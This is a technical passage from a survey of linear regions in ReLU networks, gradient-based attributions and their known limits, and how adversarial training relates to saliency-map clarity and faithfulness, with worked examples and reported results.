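He didn't measure the regions in these networks, but a short calculation shows that rounding can make them narrower. We can replace $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with the largest of five linear functions $u\cdot x$, where the vectors *u* have length 1 and point in directions 22.5 degrees apart, from one axis to the other. The decision boundary and the Lipschitz constant stay the same, and the certificate now rejects no point farther than 1.02ε from the boundary. But the linear pieces are now narrow wedges. An input opposite the corner, at distance ε from the corner, is at most ε sin(11.25°) ≈ 0.195ε from the edge of its wedge. Its prediction is safe throughout a ball of radius ε, but its gradient is exact over less than a fifth of that distance.

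The gradient is still useful beyond the wedge, because it turns by only 22.5 degrees at each edge instead of 90. With infinitely many pieces, the score in this quadrant becomes the straight-line distance from the corner. The exactly linear regions vanish, but a gradient taken at distance ε from the corner still predicts the effect of a sideways step of 0.5ε with an error of 0.118ε. Leino's argument therefore counts against large regions of exact linearity, but not against approximate linearity.

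It also applies only near corners. Along a flat stretch of the boundary, a single linear piece gives a perfect certificate. Rounding a corner helps in training only if training points lie close to it, so any extra region edges should gather near those points. MMR instead pushes region edges away from training points. The simplest certificate for an MMR network requires the whole ball to fit inside one region. Leino notes that certifying every robust input this way would therefore conflict with the network being non-linear.

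As a remedy, he proposes smooth activations that preserve gradient length. Networks with such activations would have no regions where they are exactly linear, so a guarantee for their gradients requires a bound on curvature. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows how to compute such a bound from the layers. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the $\ell_2$ norm, then the fastest rate *M* at which the network's derivative can change is at most the sum of the layers' rates. For example, ten layers with a rate of 0.5 each give *M* ≤ 5. By the formula given earlier for smooth functions, the linear prediction is then accurate to within 0.1 up to a distance of $\sqrt{2 \times 0.1/5} = 0.2$. This bound doesn't work for MinMax or ReLU, because their derivatives jump.

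### Measuring region size in GloRo Nets

None of the papers on GloRo Nets and their successors discussed so far reports a region radius, though a measurement may exist elsewhere. The GloRo loss limits how steep the network is, which may shrink the hidden units' gradients. But $d_B$ grows only if the units' values shrink proportionally less than their gradients. The semidefinite network also relied on a bound on steepness, and its results give little reason to expect a longer $d_B$ here.

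A suitable experiment would have four steps:

1. Train the same MinMax architecture with the ordinary loss, with adversarial training and with the GloRo loss, using several random starting points for each.
2. On held-out inputs, compute $d_B$ with the formula for MinMax pairs, and check whether the nearest switch actually changes the gradient of the output.
3. Compare $d_B$ with the certified radius at each input, and report the share of inputs whose region contains the whole ball of radius ε.
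4. Measure the departure scale of the lead between the top two classes, both in random directions and along the gradient.

If a network is too large for the second step, the stored layer norms and a single forward pass give a lower bound on $d_B$. Suppose a pair has values $a$ and $b$ and incoming weights $w_a$ and $w_b$, and $K_{\text{prev}}$ bounds the Lipschitz constant of the layers before it. Then $\|\nabla a - \nabla b\|_2 \le \|w_a - w_b\|_2\,K_{\text{prev}}$, so dividing $|a - b|$ by the right-hand side never overestimates the distance. A large result would prove that the region is large, but a small one would be inconclusive.

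Leino's three networks are the easiest place to start because they have only two inputs, so one can draw every region. If $d_B$ near the corner falls as the number of units grows from 2 to 200 while the departure scale holds steady, then tighter certification has shrunk the exact linear regions there, but the network stays approximately linear over the same distance. On image classifiers, a larger $d_B$ after GloRo training than after ordinary training would support the common claim, provided that accuracy on clean images is similar.

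## What an exact linear explanation does and does not tell you

Suppose we have measured an input's linear region and found it large enough for every change of interest. Inside it the score is exactly $f(x) = w\cdot x + a$, where *w* is the gradient and *a* is a constant. Someone who reads this explanation may have any of three questions in mind:

- How would the score respond to a small change in the input?
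- How much did each feature contribute to the score?
- What would change the decision?

The formula is enough to answer the question about small changes, because a change δ that keeps the input inside the region alters the score by exactly $w\cdot\delta$, even if many features change at once. Answering the other two questions requires more than the gradient.

### Contributions need a baseline and a rule for the constant

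A feature's contribution depends on the baseline we compare the input with. In the region around the origin, the two-unit network used earlier outputs $x_1 + 1$, so its output at (−0.9, 0) is 0.1. The first feature contributes −0.9 relative to the baseline (0, 0), where the output is 1, but +1 relative to (−1.9, 0), where the output is −0.9. All three points lie in the same region and have the same gradient, so the change in sign comes entirely from the choice of baseline.

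Without a baseline, the products $w_ix_i$ add up to the score minus the constant *a*. At this network's origin, every product is zero, but the score is 1. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, attribute the difficulty to the fact that a linear function of *D* features has *D* + 1 parameters, while a saliency map has only *D* numbers. They prove that, in general, no saliency map can both stay the same throughout a linear region and be complete, meaning that the map and the input together determine the score.

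Integrated Gradients is complete, so it must vary within a region. In Srinivas and Fleuret's example, the function is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1, and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5), (4, 4) at (2, 2) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). The more important feature changes from the second to the first, although the same formula applies at all three points and the first feature always has three times the slope. (The function jumps to zero elsewhere, so no ReLU network computes it exactly.)

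Their own method keeps the constant and divides it among the network's biases $b_j$, the constants that units add to their weighted sums:

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f\cdot x + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}.$$

At the origin of the two-unit network, the first unit's bias contributes 2, the output's bias contributes −1, and the second unit is off, so the contributions sum to the score of 1. This decomposition is exact, but it attributes the score to units instead of features. To draw a single map for an image, Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values, rescale each layer's map to the size of the image and add the maps together, so the result no longer sums to the score.

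### The decision depends on a difference between scores

A saliency map usually shows the gradient of the predicted class's score, but the decision depends on the difference between that score and the scores of the other classes. A feature that raises two scores at the same rate can dominate the map without affecting which of the two is higher. The relevant gradient for comparing the predicted class $c$ with another class $s$ is $V_c - V_s$, where $V_c$ and $V_s$ are the gradients of their scores.

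Even this difference is guaranteed to locate the nearest change of class only if the decision boundary lies within the region radius, which is rare after ordinary training. If the boundary is farther away, the difference can miss the decisive feature, as it did at the origin of the two-unit network.

### Reading a network as a set of linear classifiers

Some researchers treat the exact local formulas as a complete explanation of the network. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) introduced OpenBox, a method that records the activation patterns of the training inputs and stores one linear classifier for each new pattern. OpenBox uses the classifier's weights to explain the prediction, and the weights of the hidden units that bound the region to explain why the input belongs to it.

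Experiments compared OpenBox with LIME, which fits a linear model to a network's outputs at random perturbations of an input. The networks had only ten hidden units and distinguished either ankle boots from bags or coats from pullovers in 28-by-28-pixel images. On 600 sampled test images for each task, OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly. LIME's were somewhat off for boots and bags and very different for coats and pullovers. About half of the images had exactly the same OpenBox explanation as their nearest neighbour. Setting the pixels with the highest weights in OpenBox's explanations to zero also changed the network's predictions more than doing the same with LIME's.

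The best case for this approach is a network with non-negative, sparse weights that Chu and colleagues trained on images of coats and pullovers. A single region contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training images, so one set of 784 weights described the network's behaviour on over 98% of its training data. A reader could inspect those weights as they would those of a logistic regression.

The exact explanation works so well here because the network makes little use of its non-linearity. The region's linear classifier was right on 89.4% of the region's images, while an ordinary logistic regression was right on 84.7% of all the images. Even if the region's classifier were wrong on all 126 images outside the region, it would be right on 88% of the total, so a single linear classifier could have beaten the logistic regression without setting any images aside. These results don't support Chu and colleagues'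 suggestion that the network sets aside a few difficult images so that a linear classifier can separate the rest.

A larger network can need many more formulas. In Lee and colleagues' ordinary digit network, no two test images shared a region, so a complete explanation of its 10,000 test predictions would need 10,000 formulas. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) offers some help with a toolkit that measures the size of the regions, checks how far each local model extrapolates, and merges local models to simplify the network. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the decomposition into local linear models to convolutional and graph networks.

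*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) obtains a linear formula for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 that reproduces the output on a particular input, with an error of about a millionth of the spread of the output values. The method treats some quantities that depend on the input as constants when it differentiates, and without this step the formula doesn't reproduce the output. But a formula obtained this way can give the wrong effect for a small change in the input, even if it reproduces the output exactly. For example, if we hold one factor of $x^2$ constant at $x = 3$, we get the formula $3x$, which gives the correct output of 9 but has a slope of 3, while the true slope is 6.

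### How much one exact formula reveals about the rest

The main objection to these explanations is that we may learn almost nothing about other inputs from a formula for one input. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if, on a random sample of inputs, it can rule out some pattern of predictions that was possible given only the prediction being explained. They prove that gradients are uninformative if we know only that the function is differentiable, because one can give a function any gradient at *x* by altering it in a tiny neighbourhood that contains none of the sampled inputs. Gradients become informative if we limit how fast the gradient changes, but not if we limit only the function's steepness, as the global bound of a GloRo Net does.

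Günther and colleagues add that a gradient is also informative if it is known to be stable around the input, which a region radius establishes. So one should always report the radius with the gradient. But this definition of "informative" is easy to meet, since any neighbourhood with positive probability is enough. A gradient that is exact only within the tiny median radius of that digit network meets it but covers hardly any of the images a user will see.

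Lim, Jo and colleagues (*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, 2024) argue that a formula built from all the active units can hide opposing effects. Their example network outputs $5 - 2x_1$ near the point (1, 4). The second feature has zero gradient there because it raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it equally through another. They prefer to explain the prediction through the first of these units alone, which gives the second feature a weight of +1.

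This is a poor answer to the question about small changes, since a small change in the second feature doesn't change the score at all. But it does reveal something about the mechanism, because a reader can't tell from the gradient alone whether the network ignores a feature or the feature's effects cancel. The difference matters outside the region. If $x_2$ falls below 3, the opposing unit switches off and the score starts to fall as $x_2$ falls.

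### Exact gradients that highlight the wrong pixels

People often read a saliency map as a ranking: the larger a pixel's gradient, the more the prediction relies on that pixel. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this reading with a procedure called DiffROAR:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients.
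2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top *k*% of pixels in each image and another that keeps only the bottom *k*%, with all other pixels set to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy for the bottom pixels from the test accuracy for the top pixels.

A positive result means that the pixels with large gradients carry more information about the class. A random ranking gives zero on average.

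For ordinarily trained networks, the results depended on the task. They were positive for fully connected networks on photographs of house numbers, and no better than random on Fashion-MNIST. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, they were negative whenever *k* was below about 40%, so the pixels with the *smallest* gradients were more useful. Adversarially trained networks had positive results on all four datasets, and training against larger perturbations raised them further. The table shows approximate results for other designs on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the pixels kept, in percentage points:

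| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training ($\ell_\infty$, 6/255) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | −5 | 15 |
| InceptionV3 | 2 | 15 |
| VGG-11 | 1 | 15 |

DiffROAR doesn't directly test which features the original network used. The new networks may learn different features, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, and the positions of the remaining pixels may themselves reveal the class. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the relevant pixels are known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

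Both ordinary and adversarially trained networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both the digit and the square pattern, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit.

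Shah and colleagues call it feature leakage when the gradient at one image also highlights places where other images have their informative features. The derivative is still correct, because drawing part of a digit over the square pattern could well change the score, so the gradient there should not be zero. The gradient describes how the score would respond to a change in the square, and it is a mistake to read it as what the square already contributes to the score.

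### A larger region does not prevent feature leakage

Shah and colleagues also analyse a simplified dataset. In its smallest version, each input has ten features. One of the first five carries the signal, a +1 or −1 that gives the class, and the rest are zero. They prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can separate the classes by the largest possible margin and still have equally large gradients on all five positions where the signal can appear. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved this way. After adversarial training with changes of up to 0.35 per feature, the gradient highlighted only the position that held the signal.

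Two functions show how this relates to region size. The sum $f(x) = x_1 + \dots + x_5$ classifies every input correctly. It is linear everywhere, so its region radius is infinite, but its gradient is the same for every input and can never single out the position that matters. Now take

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.35) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i - 0.35)\big].$$

If the signal is $x_2 = 1$, the gradient of *g* is 1 for the second feature and zero for the rest. Although the region radius is only 0.35, changing every feature by that amount can flip the sign of *f*, but not that of *g*.

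So *g* needs region edges in order to be robust, and these edges also make its gradient specific to the input. Enlarging the regions until inputs with different relevant features share a region would bring the leakage back. For *f*, using contributions instead of the gradient avoids the leakage, because with a baseline of zero the products $w_ix_i$ are non-zero only where the signal is.

### What attributions cannot reveal about nearby behaviour

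*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an attribution can distinguish two ways a model might respond to a feature, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. Its main theorem covers attributions that are complete, meaning they add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, and linear, meaning a feature with a separate additive effect gets credit for exactly that effect. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

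Let sensitivity and specificity be the worst-case probabilities of recognising each of the two behaviours from the attribution. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than guessing. The theorem has two conditions. Part of the baseline must lie outside the interval of feature values that the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the interval with simple linear pieces outside it. Large ReLU networks normally meet the second condition.

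The proof changes the model outside the interval to give the attribution any desired value. For example, the single-feature functions $f_1(t) = t$ and $f_2(t) = 4t - 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.4)$ both equal 0 at the baseline *t* = 0 and 1 at the input *t* = 1, so any complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases. But increasing *t* from 1 raises $f_1$ and lowers $f_2$.

In this example both functions are linear within at least 0.6 of the input, so the theorem can still apply when the linear region is large. We can rule it out only if we know that the whole path from the baseline to the input lies inside the region. In that case, each Integrated Gradients attribution is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, and we can recover the slope of every feature that differs from its baseline value.

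The gradient needs no baseline, and Bilodeau and colleagues state that it can always detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the change in the feature is small enough. As printed, the proposition fixes the size of the change before the model is given. This can't work for every differentiable model, because a constant function has the same gradient at a point as a function that is flat only on an interval around that point much smaller than the change. The size has to depend on the model, and the region radius gives a safe value for a ReLU network.

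Their experiments used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions could predict the response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Small linear regions may be part of the reason, since a change of 0.1 in one pixel is more than 100 times the median region radius in Lee and colleagues' ordinary digit network. However, the networks differ, and the radius is the shortest distance to a boundary in any direction.

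Even an infinite linear region would not solve the problem of ranking correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of such features can be both faithful to the model and stable. The computer-checked proof relies on the existence of equally good models that rank the features differently. For example, if two features are always equal in the data, the models $x_1$ and $x_2$ make identical predictions on it, but their exact gradients give all the credit to different features. A stable ranking would have to be the same for both models, so it would misdescribe one of them.

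### Matching the output without keeping what makes it accurate

An explanation can also reproduce a network's output without identifying the features the network relied on. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2021) studied methods that search for a small group of units that gives the same response as the whole network. Khakzar and colleagues designed a pruning algorithm to select irrelevant units while preserving the response, and applied it to an ImageNet classifier and 1,000 images. About 69% of the units it kept had been off in the original network and had switched on only because others were removed. Such units also made up about 8% of those kept by the best version of an established pruning method.

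Eshbaugh (2025) makes a similar argument about accuracy across a whole dataset in *Faithful to What?*. He trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model explained 92% of the variation in those predictions, so it would usually count as a faithful explanation. But it explained only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with 87% for the network and 78% for a linear model trained directly on the costs.

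As expected, the model trained on the costs did better, because it is by construction the best linear fit to them. It matters more that the explanation missed 8% of the network's variation, while the network's advantage over a linear model was nine percentage points. Even a small mismatch with the network can include everything that made it better than a linear model.

Eshbaugh's linear models cover the whole dataset, so his result is not evidence against using a gradient within its own region, where it matches the network exactly. His result does count against using one region's formula, or an average of many, to summarize the network. In the insurance example, the network's advantage over linear models must come from its non-linearity. In a ReLU network, that means the changes from one region to the next, which even an exact formula for a single region does not contain.

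## Robust models, gradients and the nearest decision boundary

Wang and colleagues base explanations of a decision on the nearest decision boundary, because crossing it changes the decision. In a linear classifier that predicts by the sign of $w\cdot x + b$, the boundary is a single hyperplane, and the gradient $w$ is its normal, the direction perpendicular to it. Many other directions also raise the score, but only the normal is the shortest way across the boundary, so they regard it as the only faithful explanation of the classification. They argue that robust training brings a network's gradient closer to the normal of the nearest boundary, and that this is why saliency maps of robust models look clearer.

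### Boundaries that do not exist

A ReLU network's gradient at an input is normal to the decision boundary the network would have if the linear function from that input's region applied everywhere. This boundary may be farther away than the nearest one, or may not exist. Both cases occur in the two-unit network used earlier, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.2) - 1$.

At the origin, the gradient is (1, 0), which is normal to a real boundary at a distance of 1. The nearest boundary, however, is 0.437 away, and its normal (1, −4) is 76 degrees from the gradient.

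At (−1.3, 0.25), the gradient is (1, −4), which is normal to the line $x_1 - 4x_2 + 1.8 = 0$. The nearest point on that line is about (−1.271, 0.132), but the second unit is off there and the network's output is −0.271, so this point is not on the decision boundary. The nearest boundary point is (−1, 0.2), a corner where two flat pieces meet, so the boundary has no single normal there.

Wang and colleagues take the advantage of iterative attacks over one-step attacks as a sign that such mismatches are common.

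### A bound on the gap

Their Proposition 1 limits how far the gradient can be from the boundary normal. Write *g*(*x*) for the gradient of the score, and suppose that for every input *x″* within distance δ of *x*,

$$\|g(x'') - g(x)\|_2 \le \lambda\|x'' - x\|_2.$$

If the nearest boundary point *x′* is within δ and *n* is the normal there, then

$$\|n - g(x)\|_2 \le \lambda\|x' - x\|_2.$$

The proof takes one line because *n* is computed as the gradient at *x′*. The proposition assumes that the gradient changes slowly around *x* and concludes that the gradient at the boundary differs little from the gradient at *x*.

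The assumption suits a ReLU network poorly because the gradient jumps. In the two-unit network, the gradient changes by 4 from its value at the origin as soon as $x_2$ passes 0.2, so λ must be at least 4/0.2 = 20. At the boundary the bound is 20 × 0.437 ≈ 8.7, while the true gap between the gradients (1, 0) and (1, −4) is 4. The bound is valid but too loose to be informative, because two gradients of lengths 1 and 4.12 can't be more than 5.12 apart.

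If the gradient jumps by *J* at the nearest region edge and the decision boundary lies beyond that edge, the bound is at least *J* times the ratio of the distance to the boundary to the distance to the edge, so smaller regions give looser bounds. If the boundary is inside the region, λ = 0 works and the gradient is exactly normal to the boundary, but this is rare after ordinary training.

Training for robust predictions may not supply the small λ that the proposition needs. In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) conclude that adversarial training can have weak control over attributions. By completeness, the Integrated Gradients attributions between an input and a perturbed copy add up to the change in the loss, and adversarial training limits only this sum. Attributions of +5 and −5 cancel, so together they add nothing to the training objective.

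They instead penalise the total size of the attributions, so that positive and negative ones can't cancel. In one example, an attack changed an ordinary network's explanation of a flower photograph so much that only 0.1% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed the same, although the prediction was still correct. With their training, about 59% stayed the same. They prove that the two objectives coincide for one-layer networks, so results for those networks may not show how the objectives differ in deeper ones.

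### What the smoothing theorem covers

Wang and colleagues also prove a result for randomised smoothing, which averages a network's behaviour over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. As σ grows, their bound on the gap between the gradient at the input and the gradient at the nearest boundary point shrinks. The theorem assumes a network with a single layer, $\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, and no constants. If *w* is the row of *W* for the predicted class, the smoothed score has gradient

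$$g(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot x}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)w,$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable and lies between 0 and 1.

This gradient is a multiple of *w* at every input, so only its length can change. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the two-unit network's problem at the origin, where the gradient points in the wrong direction.

The bound on the length is also weak at ordinary noise levels. In the published proof it is

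$$\lambda = \|w\|_2\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{\|x\|_2 + r}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),$$

where *r* is the distance to the boundary point and erf is the error function, which is almost 1 for any argument above 2. A mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has $\|x\|_2 \approx 28$, so with σ = 0.35 the bound is $\|w\|_2$ for all practical purposes. The gap can't be larger than that in any case, because both gradients lie between zero and *w*.

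For deeper networks, the evidence is experimental. For a ResNet-50 tested on 500 ImageNet photographs, the gap between the smoothed gradients at the image and at the boundary fell as σ rose from 0.15 to 0.35. But averaging gradients that point in different directions also produces a shorter gradient, which reduces the gap even if the alignment doesn't improve.

### Attributions taken from the boundary

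If the gradient at the input is a poor guide to the boundary, one can find the boundary first. Wang and colleagues define two methods that do this. Let *c* be the predicted class and *x′* the nearest point at which the prediction changes.

- **The boundary-based saliency map (BSM)** is the gradient of the score for *c* at *x′* instead of at *x*.
- **Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG)** is Integrated Gradients with *x′* as the baseline.

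At the origin of the two-unit network, *x′* is about (−0.106, 0.424) and BSM gives (1, −4). BIG averages the gradient along the line from *x′* to the origin. The gradient is (1, −4) on the 52.8% of the line above $x_2 = 0.2$ and (1, 0) on the rest, so the average is (1, −2.11). Multiplying this by the changes in the features gives attributions of 0.106 and 0.894, which add up to 1, the full difference in output between the boundary and the origin. BIG attributes most of this difference to the second feature, for which the plain gradient at the origin is zero.

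With more than two classes, BSM isn't exactly normal to the decision boundary, because it uses only the gradient for *c* and not the difference between two classes' gradients.

Finding the nearest boundary point exactly is NP-hard, so Wang and colleagues search for it with attacks. They run projected gradient descent at a series of increasing radii, then the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoPGD, an automatically tuned version of projected gradient descent. They keep the closest point at which the class changes. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, adding the Carlini–Wagner attack to projected gradient descent reduced the average distance to the points found from 0.412 to 0.120. If no attack changes the class, the method uses the last point that projected gradient descent reached. This happened for more than a quarter of the images on two of the four ImageNet networks.

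### How well gradients match boundary normals

Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the gradient and BSM in ResNet-50 networks, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,500 ImageNet photographs that the networks classified correctly. They reported $\ell_2$ gaps in the paper and added cosine distances, which ignore vector length, in their conference slides. A cosine distance of 0 means two vectors have the same direction, and 1 means they are perpendicular.

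| Images | Training | $\ell_2$ gap | Cosine distance | Average distance to the point found | Successful searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 59.96 | 0.44 | 0.120 | 98.7% |
| | Adversarial, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.05 | 1.096 | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 8.48 | 0.28 | 0.548 | 72.1% |
| | Adversarial, $\ell_2$ 3 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 2.617 | 74.1% |
| | Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 2.25 | – | 2.058 | 98.9% |
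| | Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 1.61 | – | 1.949 | 99.1% |

The $\ell_2$ gaps were computed from unnormalised gradients. Two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, and the first gap is nearly 60. Robust models have much smaller gradients, as other researchers found for adversarially trained encoders, and their smaller size alone would shrink the gap.

The cosine distances can be used to estimate how much of the improvement comes from a change in the gradients' direction rather than their length. Two vectors of length *L* with cosine distance *k* are $L\sqrt{2k}$ apart. If the gradients had kept the same length, the change in direction would have reduced the gap by a factor of about 3 on CIFAR-10 and about 1.5 on ImageNet. The gap actually fell by a factor of 49 on CIFAR-10 and about 21 on ImageNet. This calculation is rough because it treats averages as if they came from one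 image, but it suggests that most of the published reduction comes from shorter gradients.

Part of the improvement in alignment is real. The cosine distances correspond to angles that fell with robust training from roughly 56 to 18 degrees on CIFAR-10 and from roughly 44 to 30 degrees on ImageNet. The boundary points were also five to nine times farther away in the robust networks, so these networks' gradients kept a more stable direction over a longer distance. The ImageNet figures are less certain because so many searches failed.

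### Do boundary attributions find the object?

To compare the explanations themselves, Wang and colleagues used photographs in which people had drawn a box around the labelled object. They scored each map in several ways:

- **Overlap** is the area that the box shares with the pixels of positive attribution, divided by the area that either covers.
- **Energy** is the share of all positive attribution that falls inside the box.
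- **Positive share** is the positive attribution inside the box as a fraction of all attribution there, ignoring signs.

Each cell gives the ordinary ImageNet network first, then the one trained at an $\ell_2$ radius of 3.

| Method | Overlap | Energy | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| BSM | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.51 |
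| Integrated Gradients | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.65 |
| BIG | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.92 |

BSM scores exactly the same as the plain gradient in both networks. In the ordinary network the two maps point in quite different directions, so taking the gradient at the boundary changed the explanation without placing more of it on the object. Wang and colleagues infer that a single boundary isn't enough and BIG works better because it uses several.

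Part of BIG's advantage may be an artifact of how it computes attributions. In a linear model, the shortest path to the boundary runs along the gradient *w*, so *x* − *x′* is a multiple of *w* and each BIG attribution is proportional to $w_i^2$. Every attribution is then positive, and the positive share is 100% whatever the model relies on. Squaring also makes large entries stand out more. The overlap score also rewards positive signs. If a box covers half the image, a map with random signs scores about 0.33 and a map that is positive everywhere scores 0.5. The energy score is harder to raise this way, and on it SmoothGrad matches BIG for the ordinary network, while BIG clearly leads for the robust one.

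In a photograph of two dogs that the network labelled "Labrador retriever", BIG highlighted mainly the black dog, while Integrated Gradients with a black baseline also gave weight to the white one. Removing the black dog changed the prediction to "English foxhound", and removing the white dog left it unchanged. This is only one photograph, but the test shows which dog the prediction depended on, which a box drawn by a person does not.

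### Other reasons for clearer maps

A gradient map isn't clear just because the gradient is close to the boundary normal. Every linear classifier's gradient is exactly normal to its decision boundary, even if its weights look like noise. Something else must explain why the normals of robust networks resemble the objects in the picture.

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, look instead at the resemblance between the gradient and the image itself. They define alignment as

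$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x\cdot\nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}.$$

For a linear classifier with no constant term, this is exactly the distance from *x* to the decision boundary. Such a classifier is robust at *x* only if its weights look like *x* or its negative.

A ReLU network has a constant in each region, which weakens the connection. Let *g* be the gradient of the lead over the closest rival class and β the constant part of that lead. Then the linearised boundary distance satisfies

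$$d_D(x) \le \frac{|x\cdot g|}{\|g\|_2} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|g\|_2}.$$

The constant can even reverse the relationship. In the two-unit network, the alignment is 0 at the origin and 0.9 at (−0.9, 0), but the second point is much closer to the boundary.

Etmann and colleagues trained networks of varying robustness by penalising large gradients of the loss. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary, and on MNIST it rose and then levelled off. Within a single network, images with higher alignment were also more robust on MNIST, but ImageNet showed no visible correlation. The account may therefore explain why robust networks have clearer maps on average, but a clear map of one photograph isn't a sign that the network's prediction for it is robust.

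Resemblance to the image is also a poor criterion for a good explanation. Etmann and colleagues warn against equating the two because black pixels have the value zero and add nothing to $x\cdot\nabla f$, even though a missing pen stroke can be important evidence. A map that copied the image would have the highest possible alignment for every model.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose a further cause. Realistic images fill only a small part of the space of all pixel values. The paper proves that a model is relatively insensitive to small noise that leads away from realistic images exactly when its gradient has only a small component in those directions. Suppose that realistic inputs vary only in $x_1$ and the gradient is (3, 1). Noise in $x_2$ accounts for one tenth of the model's squared response, the same as the share of the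 gradient's squared length that lies outside the realistic direction. Robust training makes the model less sensitive in general, but the model must stay sensitive to the differences between classes. In their experiments, networks with more of this selective insensitivity had gradients that looked more like those of a generative image model.

The newest account concerns sparse saliency maps, in which most entries are close to zero. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) show that adversarial training with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations acts much like a penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, which tends to push small entries to zero. Their theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of infinite data and width, and a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual one only for particular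 losses.

Experiments with deeper networks are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, gradients became both smaller and sparser as the $\ell_\infty$ training radius grew. Sparsity also increased by a measure that doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so the trend isn't just a result of smaller gradients having more entries below a fixed threshold. Training with $\ell_2$ perturbations didn't increase sparsity by that measure. The networks in Wang and colleagues' cosine comparison were trained with $\ell_2$ perturbations, so better alignment with the boundary and sparser maps seem to be separate effects.

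### Clear maps and faithful maps

People prefer the maps of robust models. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) showed plain gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. Participants rated, on a five-point scale, whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average was 2.08 for ordinary networks and 2.99 for adversarially trained ones. The average rating for trust in the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08.

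The researchers also measured faithfulness with ROAD, which removes the highest-ranked pixels and records how much the network's accuracy falls. Higher scores are better. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for ordinary training and the second is for adversarial training.

| Images | Accuracy | Sparsity of the gradient | ROAD, gradient | ROAD, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
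| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% / 79.9% | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.32 / 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% / 80.5% | 0.49 / 0.68 | 0.20 / 0.23 | 0.42 / 0.49 |
| ImageNette | 96.3% / 70.8% | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.33 / 0.40 |

The students saw maps for the first two image collections. Their trust rose by one point, although the gradient's faithfulness hardly changed and the networks were about ten percentage points less accurate. Their ratings of the plain gradient were therefore a poor guide to its faithfulness. Robust training did make Integrated Gradients more faithful on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette.

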